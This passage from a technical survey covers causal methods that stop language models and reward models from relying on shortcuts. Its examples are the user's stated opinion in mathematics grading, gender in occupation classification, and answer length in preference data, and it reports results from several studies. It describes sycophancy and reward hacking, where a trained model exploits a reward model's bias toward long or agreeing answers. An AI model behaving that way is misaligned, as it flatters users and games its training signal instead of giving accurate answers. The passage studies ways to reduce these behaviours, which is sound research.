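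Matton and colleagues use three tests on a batch of unlabelled texts to decide whether to trust these estimated weights. If any test fails, they use equal weights.

- **Strength of the shortcut.** They measure how far the model's log-odds move, on average, when the editor switches between two values of V. If the largest such shift is below 0.5, the choice of weights hardly matters. In the worked example, the shift is about 5.9.
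- **Collapse.** If the median weight on one value of V is above 0.8, the weights may reflect how natural the edits sound.
- **Alignment.** The weight on the value associated with Y = 1 should rise as the content points more strongly to Y = 1, as it does in the table. The rank correlation between the two must be at least 0.5.

They set these thresholds before running the tests. Strict thresholds make sense because using equal weights when they aren't needed harms only calibration, while using bad estimates can also harm the ranking.

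### Results on six language models

The experiments used six models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The model judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and each input ended with the user saying that the solution was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they were unsure. In the data used for fine-tuning (further training on the task), the user said "incorrect" for 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. The remaining cases were split equally between "correct" and "unsure". The test data reversed this association, so the user usually said that correct solutions were incorrect.

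The other task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. In the fine-tuning data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women, and the test data again reversed the association. The table shows the AUROC on the reversed data, averaged over the six models. "All tokens" means that the model was fine-tuned to predict the whole text as well as the answer. The last column is for models fine-tuned on data in which V and Y were unrelated.

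| Training and task | No edits | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Chosen by the tests | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, mathematics | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| All tokens, occupation | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Answer only, mathematics | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Answer only, occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
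| No fine-tuning, mathematics | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.621 | 0.609 | – |
| No fine-tuning, occupation | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.793 | 0.792 | – |

An AUROC of 0.062 means that the model ranked an incorrect solution above a correct one 94% of the time. Averaging over edits removed most of this effect but did not make the models good at mathematics. After all-token fine-tuning, the method with tests classified 60% of the solutions correctly, compared with 85% of the biographies.

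The estimated weights did better than equal weights when fine-tuning had covered all tokens, and worse when it had covered only the answer. The theory predicts this, since training only on answers doesn't teach the model how often each opinion accompanies each kind of solution. The tests mostly selected the estimated weights after all-token fine-tuning and selected equal weights in all other settings.

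The theory also predicts the same AUROC for equal and optimal weights, so the difference between 0.700 and 0.745 suggests that the models' predictions did not exactly match those of the training distribution. Matton and colleagues suspect that the estimated weights acted as a second, indirect prediction of the label and corrected some of the models' errors. That might also explain why the estimated weights did better than balanced training.

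After all-token fine-tuning, the calibration gap (the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) also fell, from 0.894 to 0.152 for mathematics and from 0.572 to 0.051 for occupation. A simpler method that always uses the opinion "unsure" ranked solutions as well as equal weights did, but its calibration gap was 0.447. Although "unsure" sounds like a neutral value of V, it was 19 times as common among correct solutions as among incorrect ones in the fine-tuning data, which made it as strong a shortcut as "correct".

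Like other methods that remove a shortcut, the edits reduce performance when the association doesn't change. On test data like the fine-tuning data, they lowered the AUROC for mathematics from 0.961 to 0.725. When opinion and correctness were unrelated, they raised it from 0.563 to 0.725.

The models without fine-tuning are the closest to ordinary use. In mathematics they already followed the user's opinion closely, with an AUROC of 0.113. Out-of-context prompting raised the AUROC to 0.552, and equal weights to 0.609. Deleting the opinion did slightly better, at 0.619, but left a calibration gap of 0.363, compared with 0.152 for equal weights. For occupation, the models already relied on gender much less, so there was little to improve.

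### Does correctness cause the solution?

Matton and colleagues applied the anticausal graph to both tasks, but the graph doesn't fit mathematics grading well. Changing one digit can make a solution wrong, so the text determines the label.

The method can still work because its derivation needs only one consequence of the graph, which is that X* and V are independent given Y. The experiment guaranteed this. Matton and colleagues drew each opinion at random, with probabilities that depended only on whether the solution was correct, so the path is

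solution → correctness → opinion,

and conditioning on correctness blocks it. The test sets also changed only P(V|Y), leaving the mix of solutions within each class alone. Bayes' rule then gives the same constant shift in log-odds whichever way the arrow between the solution and its correctness points.

Real users judge a solution by reading it. More of them will accept a tidy solution with a subtle mistake than one with an obvious mistake, so V will depend on the text even among incorrect solutions. The shift in log-odds then varies between solutions, and equal weights can put them in the wrong order. Suppose users' opinions are worthless for tidy solutions but 95% accurate for untidy ones. A tidy solution with a probability of 0.60 still averages 0.60, while an untidy one with a probability of 0.65 drops to 0.53.

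The anticausal graph is more plausible for biographies, but editing the data also helped make its assumptions true. Only 173 of the 1,146 paralegals in the original training data were men, so Matton and colleagues used a language model to change the gender in some biographies. An edit that changes only gender leaves the job duties unchanged, whereas male and female paralegals might describe different duties in unedited biographies.

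### Are preference labels causes or effects?

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score r. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers, A and B, for which an annotator has picked the better one, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Developers train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, such as favouring long answers, the language model learns to exploit it, which is called reward hacking.

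Annotators normally read both answers before choosing, so the preference label is an effect of the text and the task is causal. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drew a graph in which the text influences the label, and a spurious attribute V, such as length, also influences the label directly because annotators are biased. From this graph they derived the requirement that the reward r be independent of V (r ⊥ V), which they enforced with a marginal maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty. Their reasoning resembles the case of measurement error in counterfactual fairness.

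Requiring independence from V is too strict if V is related to real quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects useful information in longer answers, although an ordinary reward model's scores level off beyond about 100 tokens. If good answers tend to be longer, a marginal penalty pushes the reward model to undervalue them.

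Preference data can also be anticausal. If a developer asks a language model for a good answer and a deliberately bad one, the label exists before the text. The causal direction can therefore differ between pairs in the same training set.

### Two penalties for reward models

Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional penalty, which compares scores separately among preferred and rejected answers. In their sycophancy test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." began the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected one in the other 20%. They trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test question. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers to 92.7% of the questions. The marginal penalty reduced this share to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%.

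Wang and colleagues' graph implies the marginal penalty, but the way they made these data favours the conditional penalty. They used only the label to decide which answers got the added phrase, so the phrase was independent of the rest of the answer given the label, as were the opinions about mathematics. The marginal penalty therefore has the same drawback here as in the pneumonia data.

No method was consistently best in their other tests. In one, the model classified the sentiment of reviews after training on data where every positive review mentioned a certain concept, such as food. The conditional penalty left less bias than the marginal one for eight of nine concepts, but its average accuracy on film reviews that mentioned the concept was 58%, compared with 74% without a penalty and 88% with the marginal penalty. The argument about the label doesn't favour either penalty in this test,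 because the concept is part of the review and so accompanies the preferred and the rejected answer equally. On a measure of demographic discrimination, where lower is better, the marginal penalty scored 0.058, the conditional one 0.084 and the ordinary reward model 0.121.

### Reward models without a list of shortcuts

These penalties require developers to name V in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which avoids this by naming the qualities that should matter. Crome uses a language model to list those qualities, such as accuracy and relevance, and to write versions of existing answers that are better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also pairs the same answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally. Neither answer is relevant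 to that question, so any difference in score must come from something else, such as length or style.

The pairing with unrelated questions matters because the rewritten pairs are anticausal. The label comes first, and the language model writes a text to fit it. If the language model tends to make worse answers shorter, the reward model learns from the pairs to favour longer answers.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, Crome raised average accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8% with one base model, while an earlier method, RRM, reached 82.5%. Crome was also more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of altered input, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text. Much of that lead comes from Crome's higher overall accuracy, because the altered inputs reduced accuracy by similar proportions, 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM.

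Crome's theoretical guarantee assumes that the qualities that make an answer good don't influence its irrelevant attributes. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they can, as when making an answer clearer also makes it longer. The method also depends on the language model's criteria for a good answer, and any bias in those criteria passes into the training data.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to separate the two kinds of attribute by splitting the network's features into two parts and calculating the score from only one. An adversarial network is trained to predict preferences from the other part, and the reward model's training removes any information that makes this possible. They report more accurate reward models that are less sensitive to length and sycophancy.

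The training objective doesn't fully explain this improvement. If annotators favour long answers, length helps predict their preferences. The adversarial network then removes information about length from the unused part, while the preference loss rewards keeping it in the part that determines the score. A separate penalty limits how much information that part can hold, but it doesn't favour discarding length over a less predictive sign of quality.

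Correcting one shortcut can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that methods aimed at a single bias redirect training pressure towards others. It cites a study in which language models trained to exploit either length or sycophancy also showed more of the other. In another study, training models to sound warmer made them more sycophantic and shortened their answers from 877 to 734 characters on average, so shorter answers are not necessarily less sycophantic.

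### Comparing answers directly

Open-ended conversation has no label Y, so neither penalty has an obvious equivalent. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender mentioned, and compared a model's answers to the two versions. They marked whether the difference should affect the answer, as it should for some medical questions. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn higher rewards, improved the answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups.

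The reward model was part of the problem because it scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. Its scores also aren't directly comparable across prompts, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt wouldn't affect training.

Demir and colleagues therefore score both sets of answers under the same prompt. They take the answers to the prompt about a man, change the gendered words, and score them under the prompt about a woman, alongside the model's original answers to that prompt. They do the same in the other direction and penalize the squared difference between the average scores. This reduced the differences between groups while preserving overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers when race or gender was relevant.

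The penalty requires no assumption about whether a label causes the text, but someone must decide when race or gender is relevant. It also compares only average scores. If a model gave women cautious advice and men ambitious advice, and the reward model rated both equally, the penalty would be zero.
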